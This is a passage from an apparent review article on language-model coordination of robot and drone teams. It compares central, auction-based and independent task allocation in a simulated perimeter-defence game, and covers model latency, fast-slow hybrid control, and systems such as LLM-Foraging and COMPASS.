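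In the perimeter game, the auction restarts every second, which allows ten message exchanges. A defender keeps its previous task until its list has stayed the same for three exchanges. The language models influence the bids but don't discuss them. This differs greatly from the decentralised dialogues that did worst in 2023, in which the models had to settle conflicts by talking.

### Breaches and duplicate commitments

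The auction team let the fewest intruders through. The table gives the share of episodes with a breach, averaged over every condition except false reports.

| Team | Two intruders | Four intruders | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 10% | 53% | 32% |
| Auction | 7% | 23% | 15% |
| Independent | 3% | 54% | 29% |

Overall, the commander team's breach rate was 17 percentage points higher than the auction team's, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that the data leave plausible) from 9 to 24. The independent team's rate was 14 points higher than the auction team's (6 to 22). The commander team's rate was only 3 points higher than the independent team's, and that interval includes zero (−5 to +11), so the data are compatible with no difference between the two.

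The independent team was as decentralised as the auction team but did about as badly as the commander's team, so decentralising the decisions was not enough to reduce breaches.

The independent team's main problem was that its defenders often took the same task. Ullah and colleagues checked the defenders' tasks once per second. On the ideal network, two or more independent defenders had the same task in 1,288 of 1,896 checks (68%). With the auction, this never happened in 2,035 checks. In one episode, all four independent defenders chased the same intruder. From the same starting positions, the auction team sent one defender after each intruder and destroyed all four intruders.

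When defenders chased the same intruder, they left others free. In the independent team, an intruder known to at least one defender had no pursuer 42% of the time, compared with 13% in the auction team. Comparing the two teams shows what the auction adds, but not how well independent agents could do at their best. Every defender knew its teammates' positions, so a rule such as "take the second-best task if a teammate is closer to the first" might have removed many of the duplicate pursuits.

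All the breach rates might also be higher in a game longer than 40 seconds. Against four intruders, the auction team ran out of time with at least one intruder still alive in 32 of the 120 episodes behind the table. If all 32 had later ended in a breach, the team's breach rate would have risen from 23% to 50%, still slightly below the commander team's 53%.

### What each fault changed

Ullah and colleagues measured the effect of a fault by comparing each team's breach rate with its own rate on the ideal network. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

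| Fault | Commander | Auction | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent loss | −2 (−16 to +13) | +2 (−13 to +17) | +2 (−11 to +14) |
| Burst loss | +10 (−6 to +26) | 0 (−15 to +15) | +8 (−6 to +23) |
| False reports | +12 (−4 to +27) | +5 (−6 to +16) | +3 (−14 to +21) |
| Short range | **+18 (+1 to +36)** | −2 (−13 to +10) | +12 (−3 to +26) |

Eleven of the twelve intervals include zero. The exception is the commander team's increase under short range, whose interval starts at only 1 point. That increase was 20 points larger than the auction team's change (interval 2 to 38). The other results are in the same direction, but 30 starting positions are too few to confirm them.

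A commander needs the network both to receive reports and to send orders. If a report and the resulting order each had an independent 80% chance of arriving, both would arrive only 64% of the time. When radio range was short, 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived.

In one of these episodes, the commander ordered a defender to pursue an intruder, but no teammate was close enough to relay the order. The commander dropped out after 32.2 seconds. The defender that had missed the order then took over and began pursuing the intruder at 33.0 seconds. The intruder entered the region at 34.1 seconds.

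A cut-off defender in the auction team can still act on its own bids, but the auction performed worse because separated defenders could each win the same task. Duplicate commitments reappeared in 27% of checks, and known intruders had no pursuer 29% of the time, compared with 8% when messages were lost independently.

It's not obvious why this damage didn't lead to more breaches. One possible reason is that the auction team's defenders spent 85% of their time scouting before they first saw an intruder, up from 36% on the ideal network. Without records of where their teammates had looked, they probably saw more of the arena as worth searching. However, intruders went unseen for about as much of the time as before, so the extra scouting can be only part of the explanation.

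The scouting also explains why the commander team suffered more even though its network stayed in one piece during 61% of exchanges, compared with only 14% for the auction team. Defenders that wait at their stations stay closer together than defenders that fly out to search.

Decentralisation did not protect the independent team in the same way. At short radio range with four intruders, the team let intruders through in 20 of 30 episodes, compared with 18 for the commander and 8 for the auction team.

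**Message loss.** Independent loss did little harm, probably because defenders repeat their information so often. The chance that a link loses three exchanges in a row is 2.7% with independent loss and about 12% with bursts. The tests can't show how the teams would cope with losing contact for several seconds, because a burst lasts a third of a second on average and, even with bursts, the chance of losing ten exchanges in a row is only about 0.5%.

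**False reports.** The commander accepted at least one false position in 55 of 60 episodes. Defenders in the auction team did so in 50 of 60, so the problem was not limited to central control. When two reports of an intruder conflict, the software keeps the more recent sighting, and it does not check whether a report is plausible.

A false belief can do more damage when a commander holds it, because it affects every defender's orders. Yu and colleagues make the same point about the central model that misjudged a team's progress and left every robot idle. They call such a belief a single point of failure, even though the network was working. The perimeter game provides weaker evidence for this. The intruder with the false position caused only 7 of the commander team's 22 breaches under this condition, and the difference between the commander team's increase and the auction team's could easily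 be due to chance (−15 to +28).

Ullah and colleagues did not include commander failure among the faults they tested. The commander could drop out by destroying an intruder, but the lowest-numbered remaining defender then took over, and every defender immediately had up-to-date information on who was still active. On a real network, defenders might be unable to distinguish a broken commander from one that was just out of range, and two of them might start giving orders. The study therefore tests the loss of a commander much less than it tests damage to a commander's messages and reports.

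The auction is also only one of several ways to divide tasks without a central planner. Lott and Honary compared six methods that don't use language models, in 112,500 simulations with four robots and ten places to visit. In one of the best methods for poor conditions, the robots send no bids. Each robot works out the whole assignment from what it knows about the team, then does its own part. With this method, the busiest robot made an average of 24.78 moves across 24 kinds of damaged network, close to the lowest average of 24.49. Such a method would have been a useful extra comparison in the perimeter game.

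### Why the commander did badly

The commander's largest weakness was that its model almost never sent defenders to look for intruders, a problem that had little to do with the network. Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks it assigned were scouting. Before first contact, defenders in the auction and independent teams spent roughly half their time scouting, while the commander's defenders waited at their stations. As a result, intruders were out of every defender's sight for 59% of the time they were active, compared with 41% against the auction team.

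The commander team coordinated well against known intruders, the part of the job where central planning should help most. Known intruders went without a pursuer 14% of the time, almost the same as in the auction team, and duplicate commitments were rare. The commander did poorly, however, at a choice that its prompt left to the model.

The auction team had more help with that choice than the commander did. Its formula gives scouting a higher value the longer an area has gone unwatched. Ullah and colleagues also chose default values that, in test situations, sent a pursuer after every known intruder and sent defenders at unneeded stations to scout. The commander received forecasts and a record of which areas the team had watched, but no such scores. The difference between the teams therefore reflects the formula as well as the division of control.

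The formula can strongly influence a decision. In one recorded case, a defender at a station learned of an approaching intruder, and the formula scored pursuit at 1.26 and staying at 0.34. The model marked the intruder as high priority and pursuit as its preferred task, which only raised pursuit's score, already the higher of the two. No team in the study used the auction with the default scores and no language model, so it's unclear how much the models contributed.

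The commander allowed fewer breaches when it used a stronger model. With GPT-6.1 Sol as commander and the cheap model still controlling the intruders, breaches on the ideal network fell from 15 of 60 episodes to 8, a drop of 12 points, though the interval includes zero (−26 to +3). With false reports, they fell from 22 to 4, a drop of 30 points, which is too large to attribute to chance (−42 to −18). The stronger commander still accepted false positions in 41 of those 60 episodes, so avoiding them was not the only reason it did better.

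These results weaken the case against a central commander. With false reports, the stronger commander had fewer breaches than the auction team with the cheap model, which had 12. When both teams used GPT-6.1 Sol on the ideal network against four intruders, the auction team had 7 breaches in 30 episodes and the commander had 8. Ullah and colleagues did not test the stronger commander under burst loss or short range. The missing short-range test matters most, because orders can be lost however good the commander's model is.

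The simulation also pauses while the models answer. This keeps differences in response time from affecting the comparison, but a real team would have to deal with the delays. The median commander call took 2.0 seconds with the cheap model and 5.7 seconds with GPT-6.1 Sol, but the simulation counted either as only a tenth of a second. If it had kept running, the stronger commander could have made about seven decisions in 40 seconds, rather than 40 decisions. In 5.7 seconds, an intruder flying diagonally at full speed can cover 16 units, more than the distance from the edge of the defended region to its centre.

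### How much the model should decide

In the main study, the auction team's models had little control over their bids. Each could choose one of four sets of weights for the formula, give each known intruder a low, medium or high priority, and mark up to three tasks as preferred, which added 0.2 to each one's score. A model could make pursuing an intruder less attractive but could not rule it out.

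Ullah and colleagues then gave the models much more control, letting each one set all 12 weights in the formula and multiply the value of pursuing each intruder by any number from 0 to 2. With the cheap model, the breach rate rose from 15% to 53%, an increase of 38 points (30 to 45). Against four intruders, it rose from 23% to 77%. The researchers added this comparison after seeing earlier results, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

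The five weights for the value of tasks had a fixed total, so raising one meant lowering others. Once a defender knew of an intruder, the cheap model typically raised the basic value of pursuing any intruder from 1.2 to 1.5 and cut the weights for scouting and for watching the approach from a station. This gained little, because pursuit usually already scored higher than those tasks under the default weights, and raising a value that is the same for every intruder doesn't help a defender choose between them. Intruders also went unseen for 53% of the time instead of 41%.

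GPT-6.1 Sol did better with the same freedom. On the ideal network with four intruders, its team had 7 breaches in 30 episodes, compared with 23 for the cheap model's team. Before contact, GPT-6.1 Sol gave more weight to scouting and watching from stations. After contact, it lowered the basic value and gave more weight to how urgent each intruder was and whether a defender could catch it in time.

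But the cheap model with little control also had 7. The stronger model cost 13 to 16 times as much per token, and its extra freedom brought no visible gain in this test. Ullah and colleagues did not try the stronger model with the restricted choices, so they can't separate the benefit of a better model from the drawbacks of more freedom.

*LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of language models for directing drones, recommends using models to help explain bids and changes of plan, and an auction or similar protocol to decide who owns each task. The perimeter study supports this division but shows that it isn't sufficient. When the cheap model controlled the weights, the auction still assigned the tasks and could prevent two defenders from winning the same one, but it couldn't correct bids that undervalued looking for intruders.

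## Leaving movement to a faster controller

The perimeter simulation by Ullah and colleagues paused during model calls, which took a median of 2.0 seconds. A real robot has to keep moving or wait during a call. Li, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 6.6 seconds per call with GPT-5-mini in *LLM-Foraging*. Li and Zhou report that a call in LLM-Flock can take more than 10 seconds, depending on the model.

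A robot moving at 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace, would travel 2 metres during the shortest of these calls and more than 10 metres during the longest. Two robots heading towards each other at that speed would close twice that distance before either received its next instruction.

Waiting for each answer is safer but slow. In one of Li and Zhou's sample exchanges, a robot is 47.8 units from its slot and can move 6 units per call, so it needs eight calls. If each call took 10 seconds, the robot would spend 80 seconds waiting, however fast its motors are.

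Short requests take less time. Rahman and colleagues timed prompts that asked for a single word. A GPT model in the cloud answered in 0.6 seconds when the prompt had 75 tokens and 1.4 seconds when it had 582. A model with 14 billion parameters took 0.85 to 1.8 seconds on the researchers' own computer, so running a model locally doesn't necessarily remove the delay. These answers contained no written reasoning, which many of the systems described earlier rely on.

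### What flocking by prompt costs

Rahman and colleagues also tested using a language model for the motion itself. They simulated three boids for five steps, 30 times with ordinary code for Reynolds's rules and 30 times with a separate prompt for each rule. The code took 3.53 seconds in total. The language-model version took 1,054.41 seconds, about 300 times as long, and its boids were worse at staying together and keeping their distance from each other.

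The 1,350 prompts took 1,054 seconds, or about 0.8 seconds each. One step for three boids needed nine prompts and took 7 seconds. Real robots could send their prompts in parallel, but each step would still take nearly a second.

The ratio would probably be higher in a longer run. The researchers also simulated ants choosing between a short path and a long one. Raising the number of steps from 18 to 500 increased the ordinary program's total time only from 10.02 to 10.25 seconds, so nearly all of that time was fixed overhead, such as starting up. In a language-model version, each step adds substantially to the running time, and 18 steps took 1,618 seconds.

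The language model performed better than the ordinary program over those 18 steps. In the final phase its ants took the short path every time, compared with 73% for the ordinary program, because the prompt specified when to explore and when to settle. But the ordinary program reached about 98% by 200 steps, still within about ten seconds.

### Two speeds

Rahman and colleagues recommend hybrid designs, such as a language model for strategy combined with classical software for movement. In such a system, the model picks a target or a task in a slow loop. A low-level controller runs in a faster loop, many times a second, and moves the robot towards the latest target until a new one arrives. The robot can therefore react to obstacles even when its target is several seconds old.

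The defence game has a fast loop of this kind. Every tenth of a second, the software of a defender that is pursuing an intruder does the following:

1. It predicts the intruder's path over the next six seconds, assuming that the intruder keeps its present velocity.
2. It calculates the accelerations that would keep the defender closest to that path, within the limits on speed and acceleration.
3. A safety filter adjusts the next acceleration as little as possible to avoid a collision.

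The filter uses a simple quantity. If *d* is the distance between two agents and 3 units is the minimum safe distance, then

*h* = *d*² − 3²

The filter stops *h* from shrinking by more than 5% in one step. When two agents are 10 units apart, *h* is 91 and may fall to 86.45, so they may approach at up to 2.3 units per second. At 5 units apart, the limit is 0.8 units per second, and at 3.5 units it is 0.2. The agents slow down as they get closer, and the gap never falls below 3 units. The filter does not apply to the intruder that a defender is chasing, since the defender has to hit it.

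Sometimes no acceleration within the agents' limits satisfies the rule, so the filter guarantees separation only when it can find a solution. It still responds much faster than the collision check in LLM-Flock, which may have to prompt the model again. Li and Zhou suggest a similar filter as an improvement to their system.

The paused game can't show how well a team copes with old targets. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025) deals with old targets directly, in a design for a single robot. A large model updates its output one to three times a second and leaves it in a buffer. A fast controller reads the buffer 25 to 30 times a second and uses the previous output if a new one isn't ready.

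A team can tolerate more delay when the right decision changes slowly. An order to search the north field may remain sensible for ten minutes, while an order to intercept a moving intruder may be wrong within seconds. In the 2026 version of their survey, Li and colleagues conclude that language models suit occasional decisions, such as resolving a deadlock between robots, better than continuous motion planning.

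### Three decisions in a foraging program

LLM-Foraging follows that advice. Its robots carry scattered objects to a central zone using a standard program modelled on seed-harvesting ants. The program handles walking, picking up objects and avoiding collisions. When a robot picks up an object, it counts the others nearby and may then post the location as a "pheromone" waypoint that other robots can follow until it fades.

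Each robot consults its own model in only three situations:

- **After a delivery:** The model chooses whether to return to the place where the robot found the object, follow a waypoint, or search somewhere new.
- **After coming back with nothing:** The model has the same three options.
- **After 60 seconds of unsuccessful searching, and every 30 seconds after that:** The model chooses whether to continue or to return to the centre for information.

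Without a model, the standard program makes these choices partly at random, with probabilities that its designers tune in advance. For example, after a delivery it sends the robot back to the same place with a probability of

P(*X* ≤ *c*)

where *c* is the number of objects the robot counted there and *X* is a random number from a Poisson distribution with a tuned mean. If that mean is 3, a robot that counted two objects returns 42% of the time, and one that counted six returns 97% of the time.

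If a call fails, or the answer isn't one of the permitted options, the robot uses the standard program's choice. This happened in 3 of 53,189 calls. Each robot made a call about every 57 seconds on average. If it stood still for 6.6 seconds while waiting for each reply, it would lose about 12% of its working time. At its top speed of 0.3 metres per second, it could travel about 2 metres in those 6.6 seconds.

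The researchers simulated teams of 4 to 10 robots in arenas 6 to 10 metres wide. They ran ten 20-minute trials for each of 36 settings and compared the results with the standard program after tuning.

| Arrangement of objects | Average gain over the tuned program |
|---|---|
| Four equal clusters | 142% |
| Clusters of different sizes | 49% |
| Random | 19% |
| All settings | 70% |

The robots with language models collected more objects than the tuned program in 33 of the 36 settings. Across all 36, they collected an average of 22.9 more objects per trial. The tuned program collected more in the other three settings, all with randomly placed objects in the largest arena, but by no more than 7%.

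The comparison favours the language models because the researchers tuned the standard program for only one of the 36 settings, with six robots in an 8-metre arena and clusters of different sizes. They estimate that this took 600 hours of trial time and that tuning for every setting would take 21,600 hours. The results therefore show mainly that a general model can adapt to settings the standard program was not tuned for. However, the language models also did better in the setting it was tuned for, as the program's three wins were all in other settings.

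Some of the gain may have come from changes to the robots' options. After an unsuccessful search, the models could send a robot back to its last successful site, which the standard program doesn't allow. They also followed a new timetable for deciding when to give up. Even in random layouts, which contain no clusters to exploit, the robots with models collected 19% more on average. Comparing them with robots that used a hand-written rule and had the same options would have shown how much the model's judgement contributed. In the one decision that Li and colleagues print in full, the model sent a robot back to a dense patch it had found because it had no waypoints to follow, a choice that one line of code could have made.

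### Writing the program once

A designer can avoid delays during the mission almost entirely by calling the model beforehand. The survey by Li and colleagues finds that the most successful systems for controlling movement use this approach. In these systems, a model writes a program, a target shape or a list of coordinates, and fast conventional software carries it out. When a model instead chooses every action, the survey finds that performance falls sharply with obstacles or more than a handful of robots. It attributes this to errors in calculating coordinates, prompts that grow with the team, and misread geometrical instructions.

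FlockGPT, one of the systems in the survey, has the model write a signed distance function. This is a formula that gives the distance from any point to the edge of a shape, with negative values inside. For a circle with a radius of 4.25 units around (50, 50), the formula is

*f*(*x*, *y*) = √((*x* − 50)² + (*y* − 50)²) − 4.25

A robot at (60, 50) gets a value of 5.75, so it should move inwards by that distance. A robot at (52, 50) gets −2.25 and should move outwards. Ordinary software moves every robot towards a value of zero and keeps the robots apart. A formula like this would prevent the collapse seen in the circle test, because a robot near the middle moves outwards, and no robot has to choose a numbered slot.

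GenSwarm, another system in the survey, takes about six minutes to write a whole control program. A robot that waits 10 seconds for each move would spend that long waiting over 36 moves. GenSwarm tests the program in simulation before sending it to the robots. *CommandSwarm* (2026) uses a stricter check. Its model writes a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules for what the robots should do in each situation, and a parser rejects any tree that contains an unapproved action.

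The main drawback is that a program written in advance can't account for events nobody anticipated. GenSwarm has to write a new program when the task changes. *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (2026) describes a compromise, in which each robot's model rewrites that robot's policy between rounds while a small learning program chooses the actions within a round.

The survey bases its judgement on a comparison of different papers, not a controlled test. Most of its successful examples are also centralised, so writing the program once may not be the only reason for their success. The failures it cites came mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also counts LLM-Flock as a success, even though LLM-Flock calls a model at every step. Newer models may make fewer geometrical errors, but calling them at every step still takes time.

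*Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* compares the two approaches more directly. Two scout robots had to find two casualties, and two carriers had to lift each one together. Before the mission, a large model broke many such tasks into steps, and the researchers trained a tiny network to follow the steps and switch between them in response to events. Teams with this network completed every run within 800 simulation steps, while teams that instead received instructions from Llama 3.3 70B every 20 steps completed none. Llama's search instructions were sensible, but it couldn't keep the two carriers synchronised. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

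### How COMPASS works

*Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (Vatnsdal, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a newer system that keeps a language model on every robot but doesn't use it to control movement. The system's task is to fly an evenly spaced flock at 5 metres per second in a direction that an operator gives in words, such as "go east" or "toward the top of the map".

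The system works as follows:

1. Every robot receives the command, and its own copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, writes 160 tokens of reasoning about it. The answers include some randomness, so 64 robots produce 64 different pieces of reasoning. Each robot keeps its reasoning until the operator gives a new command.
2. The robot then processes the command and the reasoning through most of the model's layers. It doesn't ask for an answer in words. It takes the model's internal numbers at a special "goal" token, which summarise where the robot should go.
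3. A separate trained network combines this summary with the robot's own velocity and information about its neighbours. It exchanges data with robots up to 4 metres away and calculates an acceleration ten times a second.
4. The same network produces a feedback token once a second. This is a list of numbers in the form that the language model uses internally for words, and the robot includes it the next time it processes the command. Information from the neighbours can therefore change how the model represents the command.

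Each calculation includes four rounds of exchange between robots, which together carry data at most 16 metres. A flock of 1,024 robots starts in a circle about 72 metres across, so no robot receives data from the whole flock in a single calculation. Data spreads further as the calculations repeat.

Vatnsdal and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained the goal token, the feedback token and the motion network to imitate a conventional central controller. That controller matched the robots' velocities, followed the target direction, kept the group together and pushed robots apart. The training flocks had 32 or 64 robots.

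### Heading errors

With the command "go east", the flock's centre of mass moved 2.79 degrees off course with 8 robots and 0.34 degrees off course with 1,024. Over 30 seconds at 5 metres per second, the larger error puts the flock about 7 metres to one side, and the smaller error less than 1 metre.

Averaging could explain most of this improvement. If each robot's error were random and independent, the error of the average would fall with the square root of the number of robots. Going from 8 robots to 1,024 would then reduce the error by a factor of 11.3, and the measured factor was 8.2.

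Less direct commands were harder. In tests with 64 robots, the median error was 1.0 degree for the kinds of command used in training and 5.7 degrees for unfamiliar concepts, such as "where Santa Claus lives". For in-between directions such as north-northeast, also new to the system, 18 of 24 flights went in the right sector.

All these flights were simulated. Qwen3-1.7B took 4.0 seconds to respond on a workstation graphics card, long enough for a robot moving at 5 metres per second to travel 20 metres. Most of that delay probably comes from writing the reasoning, which the model does once per command, so the delay matters most when the operator changes course.

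### The text-only and central versions

The researchers also tested a version that communicates only in text. It replaces the trained network's messages with a written list of each neighbour's position and velocity in the model's prompt, much like the prompts in the circle test. A flock of 64 robots broke into 15 groups and flew at 2.5 metres per second, half the target speed, which was a worse result than with no communication.

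In the robots' written reasoning, the models used most of their 160 tokens on the neighbours' numbers and few on the direction of the command, which may explain the result. A larger model with more room to reason might do better, but it would take longer.

In another comparison, one central model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the state of the whole flock and chose an acceleration for every robot. The researchers tried three versions of the prompt, one of which showed the flock as an image. The model interpreted "go east" correctly, and the core of the flock flew east. But as the flock grew, the accelerations became less coherent and robots broke away. The model also returned the wrong number of accelerations more often, so the software had to query it again.

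This comparison shows that a strong language model can be poor at steering many robots, but it doesn't show that central control is poor at interpreting commands. COMPASS had a trained network for movement, while Claude had to calculate the movement itself.

### One interpreter for the whole flock

A fairer alternative would pair the central model with the same motion networks. The model would read "go east" and broadcast a heading of 90 degrees, which each robot's motion network would turn into movement. Vatnsdal and colleagues did not test this, so their results can't show whether a language model on every robot is worth having.

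The broadcast would save a lot of computation. In COMPASS, 1,024 robots write 163,840 tokens of reasoning about one short command. A central model could also be much larger than one a robot can carry. When the researchers compared three sizes of Qwen3 on vague commands, the largest had 35% less error than the smallest but needed 7.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.2.

Averaging many interpretations doesn't require many robots either, because a central computer could ask one model the same question several times and average the headings before sending anything.

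The best evidence for using separate models comes from an experiment with varied phrasing, in which flocks of different sizes received vague commands. Giving every robot the same vague phrasing worked poorly, and so did dividing four different vague phrasings among the robots. If most models misread a command in the same way, adding more of them only repeats the mistake. But when a quarter of the robots received an easier phrasing, the whole flock's direction and speed improved. The robots with the better interpretation influenced the others through the motion network, and the benefit was similar at every flock size.

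This is useful if an operator doesn't know which phrasing the model will understand. However, an operator who has a clear phrasing can give it to every robot, and a central model could read all four phrasings together. The experiment shows that a flock can recover from some poor interpretations, but separate models also allowed the robots to interpret the command differently in the first place.

Broadcasting a heading would not make the flock much more dependent on radio either. The operator's words already have to reach every robot, and a heading is a shorter message than a sentence. Once the robots have the heading, they can fly without further contact until the next command.

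*Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* comes closest to testing a broadcast. In its experiments with three real robots, a separate computer processed the operator's command and sent the result to each robot. The robots' own networks then decided when to move on to the next step. When the researchers signalled that the team had lost a flag it was carrying, the robots went back for it without calling a language model. In simulation, these networks took less than a millisecond per robot to make each decision.

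The researchers also replaced the tiny network with part of a small language model, which had 168 times as many parameters. With a limit of 250 steps, it completed 54% of the casualty runs, compared with 50% for the tiny network. With unfamiliar wordings, the figures were 60% and 50%, but each came from only 40 runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A model on each robot is more useful when the right decision depends on what that robot has found. This is true in LLM-Foraging, where one robot may need to return to a rich patch while another needs to search somewhere new, but not in COMPASS, where every robot should interpret the command the same way. Even in LLM-Foraging, only the decision to give up a search has to be made far from the centre. The robots make the other two decisions at the central zone, where a shared server already stores the waypoints, so one model at the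 server could make them for every robot.
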